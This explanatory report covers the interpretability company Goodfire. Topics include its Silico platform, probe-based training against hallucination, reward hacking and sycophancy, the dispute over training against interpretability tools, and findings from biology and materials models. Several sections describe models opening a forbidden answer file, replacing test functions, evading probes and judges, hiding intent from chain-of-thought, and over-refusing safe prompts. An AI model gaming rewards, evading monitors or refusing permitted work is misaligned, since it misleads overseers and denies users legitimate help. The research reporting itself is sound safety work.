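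Results on benchmarks of this kind depend on how the benchmark's makers plant the faults. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports experiments on models trained to have a known quirk, which researchers call model organisms. Generating the training data for one quirk by a different procedure consistently reduced how much of it tools that examine a model's internals revealed, and changed the ranking of the training methods. A vendor's success on planted faults may therefore be weak evidence that it can find faults that arise by accident.

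### Silico and its price

Goodfire sells its debugging methods through Silico, a platform it launched in April 2026. A customer gives a research agent a question about a model, and the agent plans and runs experiments, then reports the results. Goodfire also advertises a "health check" for problems such as undertraining. Balsam says Silico has features that a general coding agent lacks, including infrastructure for very large models, guidance written by Goodfire's researchers, and records that let a user trace a conclusion to the experiments behind it.

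Goodfire's subscription costs enterprise customers $1,000 per seat per month, according to The Cognitive Revolution. It includes enough computing credit for five to ten experiments a week, so each experiment costs roughly $23 to $46. Balsam says Goodfire is not making significant money on individual subscriptions, so the price may not last. Goodfire's older service, in which its own engineers work on a customer's model, can cost seven figures.

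In one of Balsam's examples, many models consistently say yes when a user asks whether someone who has had four drinks should drive because everyone else has had eight. He says a Goodfire researcher traced this to a single neuron that responded too weakly to the number of drinks, and that turning it up corrected the answer without side effects. He also calls steering "cheating" as a solution, because it can confirm a cause but doesn't repair the underlying model.

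Balsam says Baseten, which runs models for other companies, is using Silico to study how to reduce the models' memory use, and Prime Intellect is using it to automate post-training. Another user rescued a failing training run by editing the model's weights instead of restarting. These examples suggest savings, but they come from the vendor and include no figures for money or staff time. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, compares the subscription with a researcher who costs $30,000 a month, but he derived that number from an estimate that AI costs about 3% as much as human labour, not from Silico's results.

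Ai2 has no software to sell here, but it has an interest in promoting open data. It describes what Goodfire learned but does not estimate how much the method saved. Rosser and Lee provide the most useful independent evidence on cost. They found that probes and language-model judges were the best methods for tracing refusals, and that probes were much cheaper. Their probes were ordinary logistic regressions, which a developer with access to a model's activations can train without buying a platform.

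## Training models on signals from their own internals

Goodfire compared ways to stop preference training from teaching models bad habits, and found that adjusting the reward worked more consistently than editing the data. The company now has a wider research programme of this kind, which it calls intentional design. In the simplest form of this approach, a probe detects a concept in a model's activations during training, and the probe's score becomes part of the reward. This is the most disputed use of interpretability, because it trains a model against the kind of tool developers hope to use to check it.

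### What Goodfire means by intentional design

In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire's chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, wants developers to see what each training example would teach a model and choose which parts it learns. Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again.

In his example, a text shows a model doing arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's arithmetic but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. Goodfire separates the two effects with much the same gradient estimate that OpenAI used to trace an answer to particular SAE features. A person, or a language model following written principles, could then keep the arithmetic and reject the pirate talk.

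McGrath says that simply deleting the pirate features from the training update fails because the data still reinforces pirate talk, so the model learns another way to represent it. He therefore advises against fighting backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the loss. Most of the programme is still a plan, and the published experiments use simpler methods.

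### The hallucination experiment

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. They used Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model with 12 billion parameters. Checking every claim in a long answer takes a web search, which is too expensive to repeat throughout training. The Goodfire team instead had Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, label a set of Gemma's answers, and trained probes to imitate the labels. Training then has five steps:

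1. One probe finds the words in an answer that make a checkable claim.
2. A second probe estimates whether the claim is false.
3. When the second probe flags a claim, the model in training chooses to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a response.
4. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. The original Gemma also grades whether the response is legible and on topic, and the reward is the product of these scores.
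5. Reinforcement learning makes responses with high rewards more likely.

The reward probes in step 4 score the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it reads the response written by the model in training. Because the copy is frozen, the model in training can affect the score only through its text. If the probes read its own activations instead, it could earn a higher reward by changing those activations without improving the text.

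The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of every 100 hallucinations, training the model prevented about 10. Inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it prevented another 35 by making later claims more accurate. The corrections and retractions themselves removed the other 13. For each flagged claim, the system also sampled 32 responses and kept the one the probes rated best.

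A customer who used the trained model without the probes would therefore get a 10% reduction. Untrained Gemma, with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, achieved a reduction of about 31%. Goodfire's page for customers, *Large Language Models*, lists the 58% among its key findings but doesn't mention that the probes must keep running.

The 90-fold saving compares the probes with Gemini 2.5 Pro using web search. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that Gemini would have cost $344,064. A cheaper alternative is to have Gemma grade its own responses. When the team used each method to choose among 256 responses, the probes' choices succeeded almost 15 percentage points more often. But those responses came from Gemma before this training, so the comparison doesn't show how well a model would do if trained on a judge's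 grades.

Side effects were small. The trained model made as many claims as before, and its score on the MMLU exam questions fell from 69.2 to 67.2. But Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so the experiment may have rewarded agreement with Gemini's mistakes. The team checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

### Puzzles with a forbidden answer file

On November 5, 2026, Goodfire published experiments on reward hacking by Fel, Kowal and colleagues in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with about 9 billion parameters, puzzles in which it had to combine numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave a range containing the target. A separate file contained the exact target, but the model was instructed not to open it. The ordinary reward depended only on solving the puzzle in few attempts.

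The team subtracted a penalty based on a probe for prohibited actions:

r' = r − λ(M − M̄)/σ

Here r is the ordinary reward and M is the probe's highest score on any token of the run. M̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of M over 32 runs on the same puzzle, and λ is at most 0.4. If the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, a run that opens the file and scores 2 is two standard deviations above average. With λ at 0.4, the penalty cuts that run's reward from 1 to 0.2, while an honest run that scores 0.5 gains 0.4.

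Without the penalty, the share of runs in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. With the penalty, the model almost stopped opening the file and solved 96–98% of the puzzles honestly. Penalising a random direction did not have this effect, so the result depended on what the probe detected.

Fel and colleagues then gave the trained models chess puzzles with another forbidden answer file, without training them on chess. The model trained without the penalty opened the file 99% of the time. The penalised models opened it at most 0.4% of the time and solved 48–71% of the puzzles honestly, compared with 26% for the original model.

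These puzzles made honesty unusually easy to learn. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so a model that noticed this could earn the full reward without cheating. A simple program could also have detected every attempt to open the file. Fel and colleagues tried discarding runs that contained such attempts, which worked in only one of three trials. Their baselines don't include a direct penalty for opening the file, which would have shown whether the probe was necessary.

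Booth, who reported the work for TIME, says the tested models are roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems. By that ratio, a frontier system would have about 2.7 trillion parameters, compared with 9 billion for one of the tested models. The ratio is imprecise because developers seldom publish the sizes of their largest models. Fel expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would help probes, but he and his colleagues say that frontier-scale results remain an open question.

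### Sycophancy and chest X-rays

The November experiments also include a penalty for relying on a concept. A model that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender, for example, but should not base its decision on it. For a concept with direction v, the version that worked best on sycophancy adds this to the loss:

penalty = λ[(g·v)(h·v)]²

The squared term is the same gradient estimate, the product of the concept's strength, h·v, and the output's sensitivity to it, g·v. If these are 0.8 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.16λ. The penalty falls to zero if the model stops using the concept, even if h·v is still 0.8, or if the model stops representing the concept along v.

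The sycophancy test used OLMo 3 7B. The model answered a factual question, the user told it the answer was wrong, and the team counted how often the model gave in. Preference training had made this more common, even though a language-model judge found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the training pairs. Filtering the data barely helped. The new penalty kept sycophancy near its level before preference training while preserving most of the training's benefits, and it also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Several other penalties of the same type failed, so a developer may have to try several.

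For the medical test, the team trained a classifier to find collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. In the training images, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and nobody else did. Ordinary training gave 33.3% accuracy on the worst of four patient groups, against 56.0% for training on balanced data. The penalty brought accuracy close to the balanced result and sometimes above it.

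Existing methods of erasing the drain direction did about as well when the team had labels for the drains. The more useful advance was using a language model to pick out suspicious SAE features without those labels. But each test group had only 25 patients, and 56% on a yes-or-no question is far too low for hospital use.

### Why critics object

Training can lower a probe's score without stopping the behaviour. In the toy model from earlier, the anger probe gives activations (0.8, 0.2) a probability of 0.67. Suppose training moves the representation of anger to the second number, so that equally angry text produces (0.2, 0.8). The probe now gives 0.15, well below its alarm threshold. The problem remains, and the developer can no longer use the probe to detect it.

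OpenAI found a similar problem in 2025 when it penalised a reasoning model for writing about cheating in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. A model penalised this way can keep cheating but stop revealing its intention in that reasoning. This is evidence by analogy, since chains of thought and activations may respond differently to training.

Critics call training on such signals "the most forbidden technique". *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that optimisation pressure on any interpretability method eventually degrades it. The main worry is losing an independent check on the model. A developer who trains only on a model's outputs can still inspect its reasoning and activations, but if training has also shaped the activations to satisfy detectors, the developer has little independent evidence left.

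### How much the probes degraded

Fel and colleagues tested whether their original probes still worked after training. They compared training that used the probe score only as a reward with training that backpropagated through the probe, which directly changes the activations to lower the score.

| Test | Original probe before training | After backpropagation through the probe | After using the score only as a reward | New probe fitted after training |
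|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden file (balanced accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers (AUROC) | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.84–0.86 |

On both measures, 0.5 is chance. In a longer harmfulness run with backpropagation through the probe, the original probe fell to 0.30, so it tended to rank harmful answers below safe ones. The objection is therefore correct about this way of using a probe. Using the probe's score only as a reward did much less damage, and a new probe recovered the concept in both tests.

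The recovery is less reassuring than it looks because the team tested the probes on existing text run through the trained models, not on new answers from those models. This can reveal a change in the activations, but not whether the models have learned to write cheating answers that the probes miss. Fitting a new probe also requires correctly labelled examples, which researchers have for the puzzles but not for a capable model's real deceptions.

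An independent test gave worse results. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems in which it could cheat by replacing the function that ran the tests. They penalised it using either a probe or a language-model judge, but it still learned to cheat in most runs.

The probe failed in two stages. The model first learned to write cheating code that the probe would have missed even on the original model's activations. Later, the model's own activations shifted too, even though the probe affected only the reward. The judge also missed more of the cheating when the code came with explanations, and the share of cheating answers with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%.

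Task difficulty may explain part of the difference from Goodfire's result. Qwen3-4B honestly solved only about 35% of the coding problems at the stage when cheating usually took over, whereas Goodfire's puzzles had an easy honest solution. Wong and colleagues found that adding easier problems reduced cheating. They also built better monitors for two other tasks, and some of these monitors kept reward hacking at its level before training.

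### What a frozen copy can protect

Goodfire's first reply to the objection is that its hallucination probes read a frozen copy of the model, so training does not reward the model for hiding information in its own activations. The probes were equally good at selecting corrections when the team later ran them on the trained model, although the team checked only one training run. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary of the work, concludes that it was much easier for the model to change its behaviour than its representations.

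*AI 177 Part 2 Wish You Were Here*, another LessWrong post, suggests that the experiment probably applied too little pressure to cause serious trouble. A reply there points out that a model can still fool a frozen copy, but only through its text, as it could any other grader. Wong and colleagues observed that kind of evasion first, so a frozen copy would not have prevented it.

Fel and colleagues also saw a model score well on a frozen probe without becoming more useful. Their harmfulness reward cut a standard measure of harmful answers from about 0.7 to 0.01, but the selected models refused 14–20% of safe prompts. With longer training, the models produced moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the probe scored as harmless. A frozen copy therefore protects the activations better than the quality of the answers.

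### Keeping some detectors for testing

McGrath's second reply is to train with one set of interpretability tools and test with another. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as probes and SAEs, while a test before release can use slower, more thorough ones. He favours activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. He accepts that tools that share assumptions might fail together.

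In a single run of a small toy network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly removed the direction that represented an unwanted input, finding the new direction each time. When they did this at least every ten steps, a linear probe could recover almost nothing about the input, but a nonlinear probe still recovered it almost perfectly, and the network continued to use it. A developer who had kept only a second linear probe for testing would not have detected the input.

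### Whether to study it now

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and worked on the coding experiment, defends studying the method in *It Is Reasonable To Research…* (2026). He is unsure whether using it on frontier models would do more good than harm, but thinks researchers need to find out, because they already train on imperfect measures of behaviour and have not shown that internal measures are necessarily worse. He worries more about probes that developers keep retraining as the model changes, a concern consistent with the toy network's results.

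Nanda doubts that frontier developers will adopt the method soon, because their training systems would be difficult to change. Commenters on his post disagree. One estimates that the change would take a few days, and another expects developers to use anything that appears to solve reward hacking unless someone has already shown that it hides the problem, which is a good reason to publish failures as well as successes. Nanda also sees only about five potential customers among frontier developers and guesses that none would pay more than $25 million, so he would sell to companies that fine-tune open models.

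In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, host Nathan Labenz says Goodfire founders McGrath and Dan Balsam also acknowledge that the techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models today. In his own essay, McGrath calls the proposed ways of keeping an independent check hypothetical and says they need extensive testing before they are used in a frontier training run. Naomi Saphra of Boston University told Booth that the November work "could be a breakthrough", but that its usefulness depends partly on whether the gains justify the effort of finding and interpreting the internal patterns. She had commented on the manuscript before publication.

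### An experiment that could decide the matter

A decisive experiment would train a very large model on hard tasks where cheating earns more reward than honest work. The researchers would need a reliable record of every instance of cheating, such as a log of the files the model opened, and would keep that record out of training. They would train one version without a penalty, one with a direct penalty from a language-model judge, and one with a penalty from a probe on a frozen copy of the model. They would train each version for as long as a commercial model and repeat each run several times.

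Before training began, an outside group would choose several other detectors, including linear probes, nonlinear probes and activation oracles, and keep them secret. After training, the group would run them on each version's own answers without refitting them, and compare their alarms with the record. Because training against one detector might damage others, the group would also plant a second fault, unrelated to cheating, in every version and ask auditors to find it.

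The case for using the method would be strong if the frozen-copy version cheated less than the judge-trained one and the secret detectors still caught both its remaining cheating and the planted fault. If the detectors stopped firing while the record showed continued cheating, the critics would be right. Developers could still learn from a result in between which detectors they can train against and which they need to keep for testing.

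## Scientific findings from biology and materials models

Goodfire builds its platform for two main uses, intentional design and scientific discovery. In scientific discovery, the customer wants to learn something from a model, not only improve it. A model trained on DNA, proteins or crystals has processed far more data than a person could read, so it may have picked up regularities that scientists have missed, and interpretability might extract them.

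Researchers often find a feature in a biology model that represents something biologists already understand, such as the start of a gene. This is a useful check on the method but adds nothing to biology. Less often, they find a pattern that nobody had connected with a disease, which remains a hypothesis until experiments confirm it. Goodfire's work with its partners has recovered much known biology and produced a few hypotheses that have not yet been tested experimentally.

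### Known biology in Evo 2

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, trained the model Evo 2 to predict the next letter of DNA, using about 9 trillion letters from all domains of life. The training data did not label where genes begin or end. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team that included Goodfire researchers trained an SAE on layer 26 of a 7-billion-parameter version to see what the model had learned.

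For each DNA letter, the SAE rewrites 4,096 activations using a set of 32,768 features. It was trained on a billion letters, half from prokaryotes (bacteria and other organisms without a cell nucleus) and half from eukaryotes (such as plants and animals). This SAE limits how many features can be active instead of penalising their total strength. In a batch of B letters, it keeps the 64 × B largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Because the limit applies to the whole batch rather than to each letter, complicated stretches of DNA can use more features than simple ones.

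Labelling the features was harder than with a language model, because people can't read DNA as they read text. The team therefore took stretches of DNA that biologists had already annotated, for example as containing a certain kind of gene, and searched for features that were much more active there than elsewhere. This method efficiently finds features for known biological concepts, but it can't label features that represent unknown ones.

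The search found features for the boundaries between exons, the parts of a gene that a cell keeps, and introns, the parts it cuts out. Other features matched the binding sites of proteins that switch genes on, and stretches of DNA that code for the helices and sheets in folded proteins. One feature became active just after mutations that garble the rest of a gene. The exon features also marked out genes in the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data, though a mammoth's genes closely resemble an elephant's. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Evo 2's SAE features were more interpretable than its raw activations in 42 of 55 tests on genomic concepts, which supports the general approach.

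The feature that came closest to a new finding responds to prophages, viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. It was active in some regions that contained genes typical of prophages but that existing software had not marked as viral. It was also active on the snippets of viral DNA that bacteria store in their CRISPR regions as a defence, and it stayed active when the researchers replaced the snippets with scrambled DNA. Brixi and colleagues take this to mean that Evo 2 associates the snippets with viruses and has not just memorised viral sequences. The feature may instead respond to the regular layout of a CRISPR region, whatever the snippets contain.

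*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the feature as a prophage detector on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. The scores below range from −1 to 1, where 0 means chance performance.

| Detector | Score |
|---|---|
| geNomad, a conventional tool | about 0.79 |
| Classifier trained on Evo 2's activations | 0.680 |
| ProkBERT-mini, a DNA model with 110 million parameters | 0.658 |
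| Evo 2's prophage feature | 0.636 |

The feature detected prophages fairly well considering that no one had trained it to, but its signal was clean in some genomes and noisy in others. A microbiologist looking for prophages would do better with geNomad.

Conventional tools, however, depend heavily on known viral genes and may miss unfamiliar viruses, so a DNA model could be more useful for finding those. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed 305 regions that at least two of the tested models had flagged outside the published annotations. They judged 22 (about 7%) to be likely viruses and most of the rest to be ambiguous or other kinds of mobile DNA. A laboratory could follow up these hypotheses, but they came from comparing several models' predictions, not from examining any model's features.

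### Protein models

In *InterPLM* (2024), Simon and Zou did similar work on ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. They matched its SAE features to as many as 143 known concepts, such as binding sites, but matched individual neurons to only 15. Some features were active on proteins whose database entries lacked the matching annotation, which suggested that the entries were incomplete, a modest discovery that a biologist can check quickly.

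Adams and colleagues (2025), who built InterProt, a viewer for protein features, trained linear probes on SAE features to predict properties such as how well a protein withstands heat. The probes identified parts of the sequence that biologists already knew to matter. Where predictive features had no known function, the team could only suggest possible functions.

*GOLF* applies an SAE from ESM-2 to one region of myocilin, a protein whose mutations can cause glaucoma. To find features connected with disease, it trains a regression to predict the scores given by EVE, another model that estimates how harmful a mutation is. The resulting features therefore help explain EVE's predictions. They may also explain the disease, depending on how accurate EVE is for this protein.

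### Explaining genetic variants

Doctors who sequence a patient's genome often find a variant that nobody can interpret. ClinVar, a public database, lists 4.2 million variants, and about 2 million of them are labeled "uncertain significance". Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes the company's attempt with Mayo Clinic to interpret such variants using Evo 2.

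One probe predicts whether a genetic variant causes disease. Other probes predict known biological annotations, such as the sites where a cell cuts and joins a gene's RNA. Goodfire compares these other probes' predictions for the normal and altered sequences to identify which functions the variant may disrupt. A language model then turns the differences into a written explanation.

The disease probe had an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 single-letter variants, and Goodfire reports that it beat existing tools across different types of variant. Most of that performance comes from training on labelled variants. *Beyond the Black Box*, a study of variants in the gene ACVRL1, used Evo 2 without a trained probe and scored each variant by how unlikely the altered sequence was under the model. On 39 variants that several tools could score, Evo 2's AUROC was 0.708, against 0.847 for CADD, an older method,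 and 0.935 for AlphaMissense, a Google DeepMind model. Only 11 of the 39 variants were in the benign group, so the exact figures are unreliable.

The explanations have weaker support. Goodfire had a language model grade the explanations for 154 well-studied variants. They averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for explanations written from basic information about each variant. A more useful comparison would have given the same language model the output of conventional annotation software. The preprint was still under peer review when Goodfire described it. The tool may help a genetic counsellor, but Goodfire acknowledges that these probes can reveal only mechanisms biologists already know.

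### A signal for Alzheimer's disease in blood

Goodfire's main claim to a new scientific finding comes from its work with Prima Mente, an AI neuroscience company with its own laboratory. Prima Mente trains models on the epigenome, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. It trained its 7-billion-parameter Pleiades model on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA, including records of methylation, one of these marks.

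Dying cells release short fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente trained a classifier on the activations of the Pleiades model to estimate from these fragments whether a person has Alzheimer's disease. The training data came from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a diagnosis. The Pleiades preprint, *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, reports high accuracy. But Prima Mente did not know which signals the classifier relied on. The company had thousands of possible markers to choose from and limited laboratory time, according to Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection*.

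Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) sets out how the two companies narrowed these down:

1. They trained probes on Pleiades's last layer. The probes could read a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but were worse at telling where in the genome it came from.
2. They trained an SAE on the same layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.
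3. They plotted the activations and found that fragments of increasing length lay along a U-shaped curve. The curve changed shape around certain lengths, including 147 and 167 DNA letters.
4. They built a much simpler classifier from fragment lengths alone and tested it on other people.

The two lengths reflect how cells pack their DNA, winding it around spools of protein called nucleosomes. About 147 letters fit around one spool, and 167 includes the short link to the next. Where the DNA breaks depends partly on how the cell packed it, so fragment lengths can carry information about the cells that died.

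For the simple classifier, the team calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate inputs. It converted each person's values to ranks, which reduces differences caused by how a laboratory handled the samples. It then repeated its selection procedure on 100 random resamples of the training group and kept the 11 inputs chosen at least 90% of the time. A logistic regression, the same kind of formula as a linear probe, combined these into one score.

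The test group was 25 people from a separate study, OPTIMA. The team applied the same procedure to two rival kinds of signal, methylation and an estimate of which cell types the fragments came from.

| Signal | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

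The trade publication GEN had earlier reported that Pleiades identified DNA from brain and immune cells as predictors of the disease, but cell type alone was almost useless for predicting it in the OPTIMA group. Goodfire itself had expected methylation to be the main signal.

A sample of 25 people is very small. If 12 of them had the disease, moving one patient's score from the top of the list to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 1/12, or about 0.08. The interval for fragment length overlaps heavily with the other two, so the results don't firmly establish that fragment length generalises better. But with 12 patients and 13 healthy people, a signal with no predictive value would reach an AUROC of 0.78 only about once in 100 attempts, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole result.

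A confounder, meaning some other difference between patients and controls, is harder to exclude. The way a laboratory stores and processes blood can change fragment lengths, and if patients' samples were handled differently from controls', a classifier could learn that difference. The OPTIMA samples differed in age, method of diagnosis and possibly handling, so the test is a reasonable check. But OPTIMA is also an Oxford project, and the two groups may share local practices. The classifier was no better than chance on people with Parkinson's disease (0.51). Goodfire takes this as a sign that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's, but a classifier that relied on a quirk of the Alzheimer's samples would also fail on people with Parkinson's.

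The result is better described as a promising hypothesis, although Goodfire calls it "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model in its funding announcement. In the study, Goodfire says that interpretability shows what drives a prediction, but not whether this reflects the disease. Validation in larger groups was under way when the study appeared, and both of Goodfire's accounts describe tests by the two companies but no outside replication.

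### Whether ordinary statistics would have found it

The final classifier is an ordinary statistical regression on 2,478 measures. A researcher with the same blood data could have calculated those measures and fitted the regression without Pleiades. Cancer researchers already used fragment lengths in this way, and the special role of fragments 167 letters long had been in the literature for years. For comparison, Goodfire ran methylation and cell type through the same procedure, which shows how easily a team can try other signals.

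According to Goodfire, nobody had systematically tried fragment lengths for Alzheimer's. The company describes its contribution as "hypothesis triage", meaning deciding what to test first. Triage is most valuable where each test is expensive, as in a laboratory, but the first test here was a regression on data Prima Mente already had.

Having a good reason to test one signal first has some value even when tests are easy to run. In a group of 12 patients and 13 healthy people, a worthless signal reaches an AUROC of 0.70 about one time in 20, so researchers who tried 20 such signals would expect one to look fairly good by luck. Goodfire chose fragment length because of a classifier trained on the Oxford group, so the OPTIMA test was still fair.

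Prima Mente could measure what interpretability added by giving the 81 training samples to several statisticians who have not seen Pleiades and asking each to name the most promising signal before anyone looks at the test group. If most chose fragment length, the model was unnecessary for this finding. If few did, Goodfire would have evidence that interpreting a model can direct scientists to something they would otherwise overlook.

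### Candidate materials

Goodfire's work on materials had a more practical result. Its partner, Radical AI, uses AI models to propose new materials and uses robots to make and test them. When they announced the partnership, Goodfire hoped to extract physical principles from materials models, but the two companies later reported a better way to generate candidate materials.

Goodfire's *Using Self-Correcting Search to Accelerate Materials Discovery* (2026) uses MatterGen, a model that starts with a random arrangement of atoms and removes noise over many steps to produce a crystal. Developers can fine-tune it to generate crystals with a chosen property, in this case a band gap of 4 to 6 electronvolts. The band gap is the energy an electron needs to move freely through a material, and it largely determines whether the material conducts, insulates or works as a semiconductor. Pushing the model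 more strongly toward this range produces more crystals within it, but too many are alike.

The team trained a probe to predict the finished crystal's band gap from the model's activations partway through generation. At each step, the program compares the probe's predictions before and after a proposed change. It accepts any change that improves the predicted band gap. It also accepts some that worsen it, because the search could otherwise get stuck, but the more a change worsens the prediction, the less likely the program is to accept it.

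The headline figure is about 30% more viable candidates, though a caption gives about 27%. Goodfire counts a candidate as viable if it meets three conditions:

- **Stable:** its calculated energy is low enough that it probably would not break down into simpler compounds.
- **Unique:** it differs from the other candidates in the batch.
- **Novel:** it is not a known material, which researchers usually check by looking in the model's training data.

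To count towards the 30%, a candidate must also have a calculated band gap in the target range. A computer can check all of this, often with machine-learning approximations of the slower quantum calculations. Goodfire does not report that anyone has made any of the new candidates. A laboratory may not find a way to produce a material even if its energy is stable.

Goodfire says that 6.5% of MatterGen's ordinary samples were viable and in range. If that is the baseline, the improvement raises the number from 65 to about 83 or 85 per 1,000. A laboratory could get the same number by generating 30% more ordinary samples and discarding the failures. The new method saves money only if running the probe and repeating rejected steps cost less than generating and checking those extra samples. Goodfire's account doesn't include that comparison. The saving would be larger if each candidate needed a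 full quantum calculation, which can take a long time.

Some of the gain is clearly real, since the probe-guided search did better at every targeting strength the team tried. But the search didn't reveal a new principle about semiconductors. The team used the probe to estimate band gap with little compute, much as Rakuten uses probes to detect phone numbers.

### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

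Scientific discovery in Goodfire's sense requires people to learn something from the model. The most direct test of whether they can comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. Co-author Tom McGrath later co-founded Goodfire.

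The team represented a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations. It found candidate concepts by comparing activations along AlphaZero's chosen line of play with those along a worse line. The team kept concepts that seemed new compared with human games and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. The team then chose chess positions that strongly showed each remaining concept.

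Four players then solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

The four grandmasters' improvement is encouraging because players at that level have little left to gain from ordinary practice puzzles. But no comparison group studied the same number of AlphaZero's moves without the selected concepts, so the players may have improved because they grew used to AlphaZero's style or because the last puzzles were easier. If each player had an even chance of improving without learning anything, all four would improve one time in 16. In the later version of the paper, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call the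 human study preliminary and the result a proof of concept.

The players also learned from examples, without having to put a concept into words. This may be enough for chess, where a player needs only to find good moves, but a drug company or hospital needs to know what to measure. A program can also evaluate a chess move in seconds, whereas finding out whether a blood marker predicts Alzheimer's can take years.

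### What partners pay for and who owns a discovery

Prima Mente wanted to choose markers for laboratory testing, look for drug targets and improve its model. Goodfire placed researchers in Prima Mente's team to build the SAEs, trace the predictions and test the signals. The customer story lists the service as Goodfire's Ember platform, but much of what Prima Mente received was evidently skilled labour. Goodfire does not disclose the price.

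Mayo Clinic's arrangement is less clear. Goodfire's announcement describes a collaboration to search genomics models for disease markers, check the models' predictions and reduce bias. It mentions no fee, but discloses that Mayo has a financial interest in the technology and will spend any revenue on its non-profit work. Mayo may therefore earn money from the project and may pay Goodfire nothing.

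These accounts do not specify who would own a new marker or material. The contracts presumably do, but the companies have not published them. American patent law also limits what anyone could own. In *Mayo Collaborative Services v. Prometheus* (2012), the Supreme Court rejected patents based on the link between the level of a drug's by-products in a patient's blood and the right dose, because it considered this link a law of nature. A link between fragment length and Alzheimer's looks similar, so a company in Prima Mente's position would probably have to rely on its blood samples, its model and regulatory approval for a finished test, rather than a patent on the link.

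A new material is easier to patent than a correlation because it is a physical thing. But an inventor generally has to explain how to make the material, and Radical AI would have to work that out in its laboratory.

The Arc Institute released Evo 2's parameters, code and training data, and anyone can download the SAE as *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed*. This openness let Lindsey and colleagues test the prophage feature without asking Goodfire, but it also means that a competitor could find the next useful feature first.

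## Venture-funded interpretability companies

Goodfire's scientific partners have not disclosed what, if anything, they pay the company. Its investors have put in about $207 million over three funding rounds, and that money has supported much of the research described so far. The investment has to earn a return eventually, so Goodfire needs customers who will pay for more than a research project.

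### Three rounds in eighteen months

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in June 2024. Ho and Balsam had worked together at RippleMatch, a recruiting company Ho founded, and McGrath had helped found Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Contrary Research traces the idea for Goodfire to a LessWrong post Ho wrote six months before the founding. He argued that companies could grow much faster than non-profits and would bring a different pool of money to AI safety. He also thought that startups working on short-term safety problems would become well placed to work on long-term ones.

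| Announced | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation | Product, as Goodfire described it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed | Not disclosed | Tools for developers to debug and edit models |
| April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | $200 million | Ember, a platform meant to work with any model |
| February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | $1.25 billion | A "model design environment" for selected partners |

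Goodfire's first product was for ordinary software developers. Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, compared it to brain surgery on a model and said it could reduce the need for expensive retraining and trial-and-error prompting. Ember, which followed four months later, closely matched this description. In *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Goodfire still presented Ember as its flagship but promised more from it, including new ways to train models and the discovery of knowledge hidden inside them.

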